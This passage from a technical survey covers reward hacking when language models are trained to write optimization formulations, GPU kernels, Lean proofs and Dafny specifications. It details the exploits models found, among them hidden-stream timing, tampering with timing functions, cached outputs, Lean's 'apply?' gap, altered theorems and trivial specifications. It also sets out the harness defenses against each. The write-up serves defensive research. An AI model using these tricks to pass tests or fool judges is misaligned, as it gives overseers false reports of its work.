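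Most of the wrong accusations concerned formulations that allowed fractional values where the reference also allowed them. Unstated assumptions also reduced the accuracy of FLARE-NL, even though it compares two formulations. When Robbins and colleagues left the assumptions out of the prompt and let the models supply their own, accuracy fell from 100% to 93.2% for Claude Opus 5 and from 96.3% to 75.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the golf-cart problem, a judge that assumes a staff member drives each cart would reject the answer of 29.

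StepORLM uses a language model to judge the intermediate steps of an answer, such as the choice of variables, the objective and the constraints. This can show the policy which step went wrong, whereas a judgment of the whole answer gives only one verdict. But errors in these judgments feed directly into training.

### Using the checks as rewards

Most of these checks have not been used as rewards. The exceptions are VRPCoder's test plans, StepORLM's judgments of steps, and LP-file features, which influence training in SIRL and *Beyond Verified Answers*. ORGEval, EquivaMap, SOVER, FLARE and OptArgus have been used to evaluate finished formulations, and Liu et al. use Opt-Verifier to revise answers, not to train the model that wrote them. Guan et al. and Lu et al. train on the objective value for a single set of data.

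A formal comparison needs a trusted formulation for every training problem, which is harder to get than a trusted objective value. If about 30% of the worked solutions in a synthetic dataset are faulty, as Ding and colleagues suggest for ORLM's dataset, some of the faulty ones will still give the right objective value. These do no harm under OMSO's rule, but each would make a verifier that uses a strict structural comparison reject every correct rollout for its problem.

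A model judge avoids this problem but makes other mistakes. Suppose 100 rollouts match the reference value and 20 of them are wrong, which is close to the rate Li and colleagues found for SIRL. With the error rates of the five-vote judge, about 71 correct rollouts and one wrong one would remain. The share of wrong rollouts would fall from 20% to about 2%, but the judge would also reject nine correct ones. However, those error rates come from artificial mistakes. A policy in training could learn to write errors that the judge misses, or explanations that lead it to accept wrong answers. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of this kind of risk.

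A trainer can limit the cost by running the slower checks only on rollouts that pass the cheap ones. If 200 of the 512 rollouts in an update match the reference value, checking those 200 would cost about $10 with FLARE-NL or about $236 with Lean proofs.

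## Exploits of compilers and speed tests

Graphics processors do most of the arithmetic in AI models. They run small programs called *kernels*, and writing a fast one takes detailed knowledge of the hardware. Several groups have trained language models to write kernels, and most train or test them on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. In each task, the model is given a working program in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for AI, and has to write a faster program with the same outputs. It usually writes this program in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its graphics processors.

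These programs are easier to check than optimization models in one respect. The reference program can compute the right output for any input, so the verifier doesn't depend on a single stored number like 29. But the policy also has access to the reference program, and the reward depends on running time, which is harder to measure than an objective value.

### From compilation to reward

The verifier compiles the policy's program, runs it and the reference program on the same sample inputs, compares the outputs, and times both. The *speedup* is the reference program's time divided by the policy's program's time.

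| Stage | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compile | The code is valid | Whether it computes the right thing |
| Compare outputs | The outputs agree, within a tolerance, on the sampled inputs | Which code produced them, and what happens on other inputs |
| Time the run | A certain time passed between two markers | Whether all the work took place between them |
| Compute the speedup | One measured time is shorter than the other | Whether the program is faster outside the harness |

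*Kevin* gives a wrong program a reward of 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup over the reference program. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds, a correct program that takes 5 earns 2.3, and one that takes 20 earns 0.8. A program that simply runs the reference code takes 10 and earns 1.3, often more than the model earned by writing its own code. Even after training, the model's correct attempts averaged only about 0.87 times PyTorch's speed, which gives a reward of 1.17.

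*Kevin* also tried giving partial credit for code that compiled or ran. The policy then produced programs that compiled but gave wrong outputs. SIRL's execution reward carries the same risk.

Later systems limit the reward for extreme speedups. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) uses a logistic curve that levels off at 1. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses four fixed rewards. A wrong program gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the correct program takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats PyTorch's own compiler by that margin. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) describes CUDAPERF, a system that rewards the logarithm of the speedup, capped at a speedup of 16.

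| System | Reward for a correct program | If 2 times as fast | If 18 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Kevin* | 0.3 + speedup | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5, Tehrani and colleagues | 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.8 − speedup)) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| CUDA Agent, Dai and colleagues | 1, 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CUDAPERF, Mahmud and colleagues | log₂(speedup), at most 4 | 1 | 4 |

(The baselines differ between systems, and the CUDAPERF row leaves out two smaller terms.)

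A cap on the reward has less effect under GRPO than the table suggests. If seven of eight rollouts run twice as fast as the reference and one appears to run 18 times as fast, the outlier's advantage is +2.65 whether its reward is 4 or 18.3. A lone success in any group of eight gets the same advantage.

Milestones helped CUDA Agent find faster programs. When Dai and colleagues trained it on the raw speedup instead, 96.8% of the final programs were correct, close to the 98.8% with milestones. But only 60.4% beat PyTorch's compiler, compared with 96.8% with milestones. They attribute this gap to timing outliers and a bias toward tasks that are easy to speed up. The comparison doesn't show whether milestones reduce hacking.

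### Did the new code do the work?

Checking that outputs match doesn't show which code produced them. In early *Kevin* experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference program. It also wrapped broken kernels in error handlers that fell back on PyTorch, or wrote programs that inherited the reference's working code.

Switching to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model helped but did not end the problem. Some tasks combine a compute-heavy operation, such as a convolution, with several lighter ones. The stronger model rewrote only the lighter ones and left the convolution in PyTorch.

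The researchers responded with a text filter that gives zero reward to any program containing PyTorch's ready-made operators, the keywords for error handling, or the keyword "pass", which the inheritance trick used. The filter takes almost no compute, but it also rejects legitimate programs, such as one that uses error handling to report an invalid input. *Kevin* doesn't measure how many. The paper describes part of the filter as a ban on the PyTorch module "torch.nn", but the real filter was presumably narrower, because a literal ban would reject the paper's own showcase program, which uses that module to store its weights.

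They also found a bug in KernelBench's harness. The reference program ran first, and the tested program then received the same block of memory for its output, which still held the right answer. A program that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. Running the tested program first fixed this with no real drawback.

Tehrani and colleagues at the company Makora trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, another language for graphics processors. They list six kinds of hack. Their first defense is a *reachability* check, which starts at the program's entry point, follows every name the code mentions, and requires at least one of them to be a custom kernel. The last column follows from their description of this check.

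| Kind of hack | What the program does | Caught by reachability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's operator instead of a custom kernel | Yes, if it contains no other kernel |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Yes |
| Ghost optimization | Calls the kernel only in a branch that never runs | No |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a kernel | No |
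| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zero or multiply by one | No |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and discards the result | No |

A second copy of GPT-5 judges the programs that pass. Its prompt describes the known hacks and lets it flag new ones. This adds a model call for each passing program. The paper gives no error rate for the judge. Because the judge and the policy started as the same model, they may share blind spots.

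Training raised the share of correct programs from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often the policy attempted each hack.

CUDA Agent blocks PyTorch's fallback functions while the program runs, which is harder to evade than a text search. Its instructions also forbid PyTorch operators in the new program, so a policy that follows them can't keep a PyTorch operator that is already fast. But they require the policy to use cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, for convolutions. PyTorch normally calls the same library. Trainers partly choose how much of the work must be new, so a convolution that gets no reward under *Kevin*'s rules can get full reward here if the policy calls cuDNN directly.

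A program can also do less work than the task requires. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its policy gained speed by reducing the dimensions of some problems, such as the number of inputs in a batch. The prompt now forbids this, but a harness that sets the dimensions and checks the shape of the output would be safer than an instruction.

Skipping work is sometimes the right optimization. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The entries off the diagonal are zero, so it's enough to scale each row of the other matrix. CUDA-L1 found this shortcut and achieved a real 64-fold speedup, which a rule against all large speedups would have rejected.

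Some tasks are themselves faulty. A program could solve a few problems in the original KernelBench by filling the output with a constant. Tehrani and colleagues tested on a version without those problems, and Dai and colleagues dropped training tasks whose output barely changes with the input.

### Did the harness time all the work?

A graphics processor takes its instructions from queues called *streams*. KernelBench placed one marker in the main stream before the program ran and another after it, and measured the time between them. If the program sent its work to a second stream, the main stream reached the end marker almost at once, while the computation was still running.

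In the first version of CUDA-L1's training, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited this gap, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt was not enough to stop the exploit, so they made the end marker wait for every stream the program had created. The final system's average speedup is 3.12-fold, with a median of 1.42-fold.

This repair allows honest programs to use several streams, but the harness has to account for all of them. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) forbid extra streams altogether in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems. Some programs then can't match baselines built with PyTorch's compiler, but the researchers accept this because they expect large kernels to gain little from several streams.

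Lin and colleagues had AI agents write fast programs to serve as the benchmark's baselines, and rejected 589 of the roughly 4,060 submissions (14.5%) for using exploits.

| Main reasons for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced numerical precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work on hidden streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reuse of stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |

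These submissions came from agents being evaluated, not trained. The figures show that agents competing on speed often submit exploits even when training on this benchmark hasn't reinforced the behavior. They don't show how training would change the rate, and they exclude any exploits that the checks missed.

The harness runs each program many times to get a stable measurement, so a program can compute the answer once, store it, and return it in the timed runs. Code written by CUDA-L1's policy did this and identified repeated inputs by their memory address. It sometimes returned the answer to a different input, but the comparison was loose enough for a few of these wrong answers to pass. SOL-ExecBench copies the inputs to new addresses before each run, which takes some extra time and memory. A program can still identify an input by its contents, so SOL-ExecBench also uses a language model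 to check the code.

Another exploit delays the calculation until after timing ends. The program returns an object that looks like a result but performs the calculation only when the harness compares it with the reference output. Users on GitHub found this in CUDA-L1's programs. Li and colleagues now require the output to be an ordinary PyTorch array, backed by real memory, before timing ends. This check adds little overhead, but it also excludes legitimate programs that return a custom type of array.

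In one SOL-ExecBench case, the program recorded a sequence of operations to replay them quickly. The recording step did the calculation and filled in the correct output. But the recorded sequence was empty because a library wasn't configured with the correct stream, so the timed replays did nothing.

Timings are noisy even when a program doesn't cheat. CUDA-L1 gives each program its own GPU for 30 minutes, alternates it with the reference program in random order, and takes the median of seven averages. Timing 512 programs this way would take 256 GPU-hours. If the speedup exceeds 3x, or is more than twice the previous best, CUDA-L1 repeats the test on a second GPU and accepts the result only if the two measurements are within 10% of each other. This catches hardware glitches, but a program that hides work from the timer by running it on another stream will appear just as fast on the second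 GPU.

SOL-ExecBench has a check that doesn't depend on knowing the exploit. For each problem, it estimates the shortest possible running time on the hardware:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

For one problem, the estimate is 0.06 milliseconds. If a program appears to finish in 0.02 milliseconds, either the estimate is wrong or the timing left out some of the work, so Lin and colleagues treat the result as a reason to investigate. An exploit that reports 0.07 milliseconds would pass this check. The estimate also ignores the values in the data, so a legitimate program that uses repeated values to save work could run faster than the estimate.

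### Was the result accurate enough?

The most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench was to calculate with 16-bit numbers when the task called for 32-bit ones, then convert the result back. A 16-bit number takes half the memory but holds about three significant digits instead of about seven. The program still does real work and is faster, so the only question is whether the loss of accuracy matters.

Lin and colleagues allow lower precision on some problems if the output still meets a tight tolerance. They set the tolerance by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, measuring how much its output varies, and adding a 25% margin. This calibration must be repeated for each problem. A tight tolerance can also reject a legitimate kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order, since this changes the rounding.

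CUDA Agent allows much larger errors. Its absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.01, so under PyTorch's usual rule, an output can be off by 0.02 when the correct value is 1. When the correct value is 0.005, a program can return 0 and pass. Dai and colleagues list reduced precision among the policy's useful optimizations. The same program could therefore count as an exploit in one system and a success in the other, so their hacking rates would not be comparable.

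Wrong programs can also pass when they are tested on too few inputs. Li and colleagues check every program on 1,000 random inputs because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient. CUDA Agent uses five, following KernelBench. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of passing five independent tests, but only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000. Random values don't test other input sizes, so SOL-ExecBench runs most problems at about 16 sizes. Wrong programs can pass small sets of unit tests for ordinary code in the same way.

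### Was the measuring code untouched?

The 134 submissions that altered timing functions changed the function that reports elapsed time, so the harness received a false number and the submissions did not need to hide any work. This is possible when the submitted program and the timer run in the same Python process, where one piece of code can replace a function that another uses.

SOL-ExecBench compares the memory addresses of a list of important functions before and after each run. It also starts a new process for each submission so that one submission can't affect the next. These checks add some running time and protect only the functions on the list. CUDA Agent uses file permissions to stop the policy from editing its test and timing scripts.

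A language model that reads the source code can catch some of the remaining exploits, but a few SOL-ExecBench submissions contained precompiled machine code stored as text, which a source-code review can't assess. Banning such code would also exclude legitimate programs that ship with compiled components. Lin and colleagues add a manual review for programs that might become official baselines. Manual review would be impractical during training, since CUDA Agent, for example, processes 1,024 rollouts per update.

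To limit the amount of checking, CUDA-L1 has a second language model inspect a program when its reward jumps sharply. The inspecting model's prompt includes the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks, and the researchers add new exploits to the database as they find them. A hack that yields only a modest gain may never trigger an inspection.

### CUDA Agent and later systems

Sakana AI published an automated system for writing kernels, but one user re-timed a program with a claimed 150-fold speedup and found that it was three times slower than the original. Dai and colleagues designed CUDA Agent with this failure in mind. The system protects its scripts, blocks fallbacks, waits for the processor to finish before it stops timing, averages repeated measurements, and gives the policy no access to web search. The trained model's programs passed the checks on 98.8% of KernelBench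 tasks and ran 2.11 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler on average.

These measures close most of the gaps that *Kevin* and CUDA-L1 exposed. But a 98.8% pass rate can't show how much hacking remained, because an exploit that the harness misses counts as a pass. The five test inputs and the loose tolerance are the most obvious places to look for missed exploits. Running the finished programs through SOL-ExecBench's checks, or through CUDA-L1's 1,000 inputs, would give a better estimate.

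The later CUDAPERF changes the reward more than it changes the defenses against exploits. Its harness compiles each program, runs at least five test cases, times five executions and penalizes unstable timings. CUDAPERF also adds a score for the code's structure, which comes from a small neural network trained to tell fast kernels from slow ones. The network uses features of the program text, such as how regularly the code reads memory and how many threads it groups together.

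On KernelBench, the structure score raised the share of correct programs from 84% to 93% and the average speedup from 4.3 to 6.41. But it also gives the policy something new to exploit, because code can have the features of a fast kernel without being fast. In Mahmud and colleagues' formula, even a wrong program receives this score, so it works as partial credit.

The CUDAPERF paper reports that its system outperforms CUDA Agent, for which it gives 86% correctness and a speedup of 3.09. Dai and colleagues, who developed CUDA Agent, report 98.8% correctness and a speedup of 2.60 over ordinary PyTorch on the same benchmark. These differences probably come from the test setup, including the number of attempts and the hardware. The gap of about 13 points in correctness is larger than the 7-point lead that the CUDAPERF paper claims.

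## Exploits of proof assistants and program verifiers

Proof assistants and program verifiers are attractive sources of reward because a proof covers all of a program's inputs, while tests check only some. In the proof assistant Lean, a policy usually writes a proof as a series of *tactics*, commands that each build part of the argument. Lean expands them into a complete low-level proof, and a small trusted program called the *kernel* (unrelated to GPU kernels) checks every step. In the verification language Dafny, code comes with a specification made up of *preconditions*, which the inputs must satisfy, and *postconditions*, which the result must satisfy. A logic solver then tries to prove that the code always meets this specification.

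A policy can earn reward without doing the task even if the checker never makes a mistake. The surrounding software may report a success the checker never confirmed, or the checker may confirm a statement that doesn't express what people wanted.

### A proof that Lean never checked

Lean users can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry". Lean still compiles the file but warns that the proof is incomplete. A simple harness therefore accepts a proof if it compiles and contains no "sorry".

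Lean's "apply?" tactic searches its library for a theorem that could complete the current step, and in some cases the tactic leaves a gap of its own in the proof. Before version 4.20.0, a bug involving a mismatch in Lean's type system could suppress the usual warning about this gap. Lean then reported success even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of school and competition problems. The other two, from the model's 7-billion-parameter version, were for PutnamBench, which uses problems from an undergraduate competition.

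Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found more such proofs when they ran the 7-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench and audited every proof that compiled. The table shows how many accepted proofs they had to remove because they contained a hidden gap:

| Attempts per problem | Whole proofs, sampled independently | Proofs from a tree search |
| --- | --- | --- |
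| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

All of them had compiled and passed a scan for the word "sorry". These are large numbers for this benchmark, since the best model in the study, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved 26 of the 659 problems with 32 attempts and tree search.

The tree search favored approaches that had produced compiling proofs, so one false success could have steered it toward more false successes. But Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher counts to the search. They also tested a model that had already been trained, so their results don't show whether its training had reinforced the exploit.

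### Auditing axioms and rechecking the proof

A harness can avoid this problem by examining the finished theorem instead of relying on Lean's messages. An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and Lean implements "sorry" as a special axiom that can prove anything. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom a theorem depends on, even indirectly, so this special axiom appears in the list even if the warning is missing. The harness can then reject any theorem that uses an axiom outside a short list of standard ones. It should also reject the answer if the theorem is missing.

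A policy could instead declare the desired result as an axiom and cite it as the proof, but the audit catches this simpler exploit too.

The harness can also export the finished proof and have the kernel recheck it in a fresh process, so the verdict doesn't depend on what the tactics reported.

The Lean community has released a stricter evaluator called comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids risky tactics such as "native_decide", which proves a statement by compiling a calculation and running it. The proof then depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that comparator doesn't cover every failure, such as the "apply?" bug. They also recommend using a patched version of Lean, checking the list of axioms, and making the checks for training rewards as strict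 as possible.

### Proving a different theorem

In theorem proving, the trainer supplies the statement, but the policy often returns a file containing both the statement and the proof. If the harness checks only that the file compiles, the policy can add an assumption that makes the theorem easy, or prove something else under the same name.

The Meituan LongCat Team (2026) added a check against cheating when training a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes cheating through altered theorems, mismatched conditions, invented axioms, and special settings that change how Lean compiles the file. The check converts the original statement and the submitted file into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure, and requires the two versions of the theorem to match. A complete proof must compile without gaps and pass this check before it can become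 a training example.

The trained model solved 97.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 72 attempts each. This result doesn't show how much cheating the check prevented, because it reflects the whole training method. The team's Lean server ran version 4.15, which predates the fix for the "apply?" bug. A proof can exploit that bug without changing the statement, so comparing statements doesn't replace auditing axioms.

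Strict rules can also reject honest work. One of the team's published proof outlines uses `native_decide` just to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. Comparator would reject the outline, although a safer tactic could prove the same fact.

A theorem statement can be wrong even when the model can't change it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. They found 4,833 possible defects, 398 of which a machine could confirm, such as theorems with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. Some defects are counted more than once because the same problem appears in different versions. Many of the possible defects involve Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a statement that looks right on paper can mean something else.

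In one problem, the assumptions were meant to make N the shortest period of a sequence. They ruled out every number below N as a period, including zero, but in Lean every sequence counted as having period zero. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and because anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof was enough. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, and a syntax-tree comparison would not detect the problem.

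### Meeting a weak specification

Program verifiers have the same weakness. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for 618 programming problems with given specifications. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Any program that changed the preconditions or postconditions, or used commands that switch off verification, also earned 0.

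The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Since each program earned 1, 0.1 or 0, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have passed verification at that point. By the end of training, the held-out average had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on training problems had reached 0.752.

Tan then read the model's answers to the five held-out problems that the training software had logged. One problem, about packing cowbells, had a postcondition that required only a nonnegative result:

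`ensures result >= 0`

The model's program returned 0 for every input. Dafny correctly verified it, although it didn't solve the packing problem. This is equivalent to a wrong formulation that returns 29 carts, except that here the specification allows the error.

Another problem was to compute the area of a farm that remains after some land is set aside. The prompt included a helper function with the formula, a × b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the function's output. The model just called the function. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but unlike in the cowbell case, the program gives the right answer if the formula is right. However, such a problem teaches the policy very little about writing programs.

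The model also converged on short templates that compiled but didn't always verify, as one would expect when compiling alone earns a reward of 0.1. Partial credit in solver rewards creates the same incentive. The analysis covers only five problems, too few to determine what share of the 0.581 came from exploits.

To remove bad problems, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection for difficulty, faithfulness to the text, and how much of the solution the specification revealed, and kept 1,149 of them. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new tasks were also harder and came from more varied sources, so the drop from 0.581 does not measure earlier hacking.

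A later version gave the policy Dafny's error messages and up to four attempts per task. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Filtering makes these gains more credible, but a language model chose the tasks, and the filter was designed to allow some specifications that revealed part of the solution.

### Freezing the specification

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also fix the specification before training, but they punish tampering more severely. Their harness extracts the specification from each submission and requires it to match the original exactly. It also checks for commands that make the verifier assume something instead of proving it.

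Honest attempts earn credit for the share of required facts that the verifier can prove, with more weight on the important ones. The harness fixes the list of facts in advance so that the policy can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones. Penalties and a bonus then produce this ranking:

| Submission | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
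| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

Cheating therefore always scores below an honest failure, as long as the audit detects it.

Partial credit can still reward a useless program. One of the paper's examples asks for the first position of a value in an array, or the array's length if the value is absent. It has three postconditions:

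- The result is between 0 and the array's length.
- If the result is less than the length, the value is at that position.
- The value doesn't appear anywhere before that position.

A program that immediately returns the array's length satisfies the first two facts. It would earn about 0.67 if these are the only facts counted, compared with 3 for a complete solution.

The partial credit worked well. The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench problems that a 35-billion-parameter model solved after different kinds of training. In annotation repair, the model is given the code and writes only the hints the verifier needs to complete the proof. In code generation, it writes both the code and the hints.

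| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The difference between the last two rows measures the value of partial credit, not of the audit, because the binary reward also required an honest proof. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same held-out problems.

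The second benchmark from Ma and colleagues, SWE-Proof, uses real issues from Python projects. Each task includes a specification of the behavior a fix should produce, and the policy writes a small verified program that models this behavior. After training, the policy solved every held-out task, up from 56.3%. When it also had to patch the real project, the best verification rate was 88.1%. At most 72.5% of the patches passed the project's own tests, which the policy never saw, up from 59.6% before training. A proof about the small program didn't guarantee that the patch worked.

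Freezing the specification also preserves any weakness in it. If the specification requires only a nonnegative result, a program that returns 0 can be fully verified without breaking the rules, and it earns the top score.

### When the policy writes the specification

Some projects reverse the task by giving the policy a finished program and asking it to write a specification. Other programmers can use the specification to understand the code or to prove properties of programs that call it. The specification can't be frozen because the policy writes it, and verification alone is a poor reward because every program satisfies the postcondition "true".

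In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write Dafny specifications, at first rewarding valid syntax and successful verification. The share of specifications that passed verification rose significantly, but their quality kept falling because the models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and write trivial ones.

The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny has to prove two things:

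1. The new precondition allows every input that the reference allows.
2. For those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

A postcondition of "true" fails the second test unless the reference is also trivial. With this reward, quality stopped declining, but the verification rate was slightly lower. On a separate set of programs that each combine several functions, the full method raised the 14-billion-parameter model's verification rate from 8.3% to 14.0%.

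The reward depends on the quality of the reference specifications, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the training set. Dafny had verified that the code met them, but no person had checked that each one was strong enough. Once the policy's specification is as strong as the reference, improving it further doesn't increase the reward.

### Testing whether a specification is complete

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference with tests. Its harness runs the program on an input, records the output, and has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so a complete specification should reject all the wrong outputs.

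One example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The weak specification covers only nonempty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
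| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The weak specification and the stronger one both pass verification, so Dafny alone can't rank them. SpecRL gives 0.05 for a readable answer, 0.15 for code that compiles, 0.30 for successful verification, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. The weak specification scores 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. A complete specification would also require −1 for an empty list and would score 1.

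The reward is zero for some trivial specifications, such as a postcondition of "true", and for answers that change the program or add assumptions. Without this rule, a trivial specification would earn 0.5 for passing verification, while a serious attempt that failed would earn 0.2. A policy might still evade the rule by writing a less obvious condition that is always true, such as "the result is negative or at least zero".

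Huang and colleagues compared SpecRL with a version of Re:Form's reward, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | About 5.4% | 18.2% |
| Re:Form's reward | About 7.8% | 17.6% |
| SpecRL | 10.4% | 24.3% |

These results are for programs that neither method had used in training. Even with SpecRL, the specifications accepted most of the wrong outputs.

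The researchers also removed the reward for verification in an experiment with a smaller model. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. The policy had learned to write restrictive conditions that the program didn't provably meet. The reward therefore needs both verification, which discourages conditions that are too strict, and completeness tests, which discourage conditions that are too loose.

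A weak reference specification can limit the specifications a policy learns to write. In one example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference requires only that a match exist if the program reports one, and it rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with Re:Form's reward added that the program must report a match if there is one in the first position. This specification was stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward despite accepting three of the wrong outputs. SpecRL's model wrote the complete condition, which covers every position and rejects all eight.

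Building the tests for about 5,000 programs cost roughly $250. Like any finite set of tests, they can miss errors. They also measure a specification's completeness against what the program does, not what its author intended. If a program meant to return the largest number has a bug and returns the second-largest, the tests treat the largest number as a wrong output, and the specification that scores best on them describes the buggy behavior.

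### Translating mathematics into Lean

When the task is to translate a mathematical problem into a Lean statement, there may be no program to run and no reference statement to compare against. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines two checks. Lean's compiler checks whether the statement is valid, with "sorry" in place of a proof, and a language model checks whether it matches the original text. A translation earns a reward of 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

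Training on 859 problems without reference translations raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.0% to 26.2% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems included in the training data. On new problems from textbooks, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 9.6%.

To see whether both checks were necessary, the researchers removed each in turn:

| Checks used in training | Valid Lean | Accepted by the judge | Both |
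| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |

When the compiler was the only reward signal, the model learned to repeat the same simple statement for every problem. When it was asked to translate a theorem about complex functions, it wrote a theorem that stated only "False". The compiler accepted this unprovable theorem because the task required only a statement, not a proof. With the judge as the only reward signal, the model copied sentences from the original problem, which preserved the meaning but wasn't Lean code.

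The full method depends on how well the judge distinguishes good translations from bad ones. The researchers tested their training judge, DeepSeek-V3, on correct ProofNet translations and deliberately altered ones. It accepted 76.8% of the correct translations and rejected 93.5% of the altered ones. But a policy gets many attempts, which makes it more likely that the judge will accept a wrong translation. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that it accepts at least one. For a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which rejected 79.7% of the altered translations, the chance is 84%.

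A manual review of 100 samples per model gives a rough idea of how many errors remain. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 50.4% of FormaRL's translations that compiled, but human reviewers accepted only 38.8%, so at least 23% of the translations the judge accepted were wrong. For an older translation model, the judge accepted 37.4% and the reviewers 25.0%, so at least 33% of those the judge accepted were wrong.

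Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking, because the judge was about equally lenient with both models. This is a reasonable argument against a large effect, but it isn't conclusive. The older model was not FormaRL's starting point, and the review didn't use DeepSeek-V3, the judge from training, so it couldn't detect errors that DeepSeek-V3 in particular missed.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* checks its translations by the votes of two judges. With access to tools, the model produced a translation that passed this check for every miniF2F test problem within eight attempts. But the same kind of check had selected its training examples, so the perfect score partly measures how well the model learned to satisfy the judges.

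### Which repair catches which error

Suppose a Dafny program takes a number of guests and returns the smallest number of carts the golf course needs. Its full postcondition is "this many carts can carry the guests within the 60% limit, and one fewer cannot". The repairs differ in which mistakes they would catch:

| Mistake | Frozen specification | Comparison with a reference | Completeness tests | Model judge |
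| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy deletes "and one fewer cannot" | Caught | Caught | Caught if a test has too many carts | Probably caught |
| The dataset's own specification lacks that clause | Missed | Missed | Caught if a test has too many carts | Probably caught |
| The specification and the program both use 64% | Missed | Missed if the reference also uses 64% | Missed | Possibly caught |

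Only the judge reads the original problem, so only it might catch all three. It is also the check that a policy can most easily learn to fool. When the policy doesn't write the specification, a trainer can avoid this risk by cleaning the dataset with the judge and the completeness tests before training and then freezing it, so that the policy never trains against the judge. Re:Form, SpecRL and FormaRL can't do this, because their policies write the specifications or statements that need checking.

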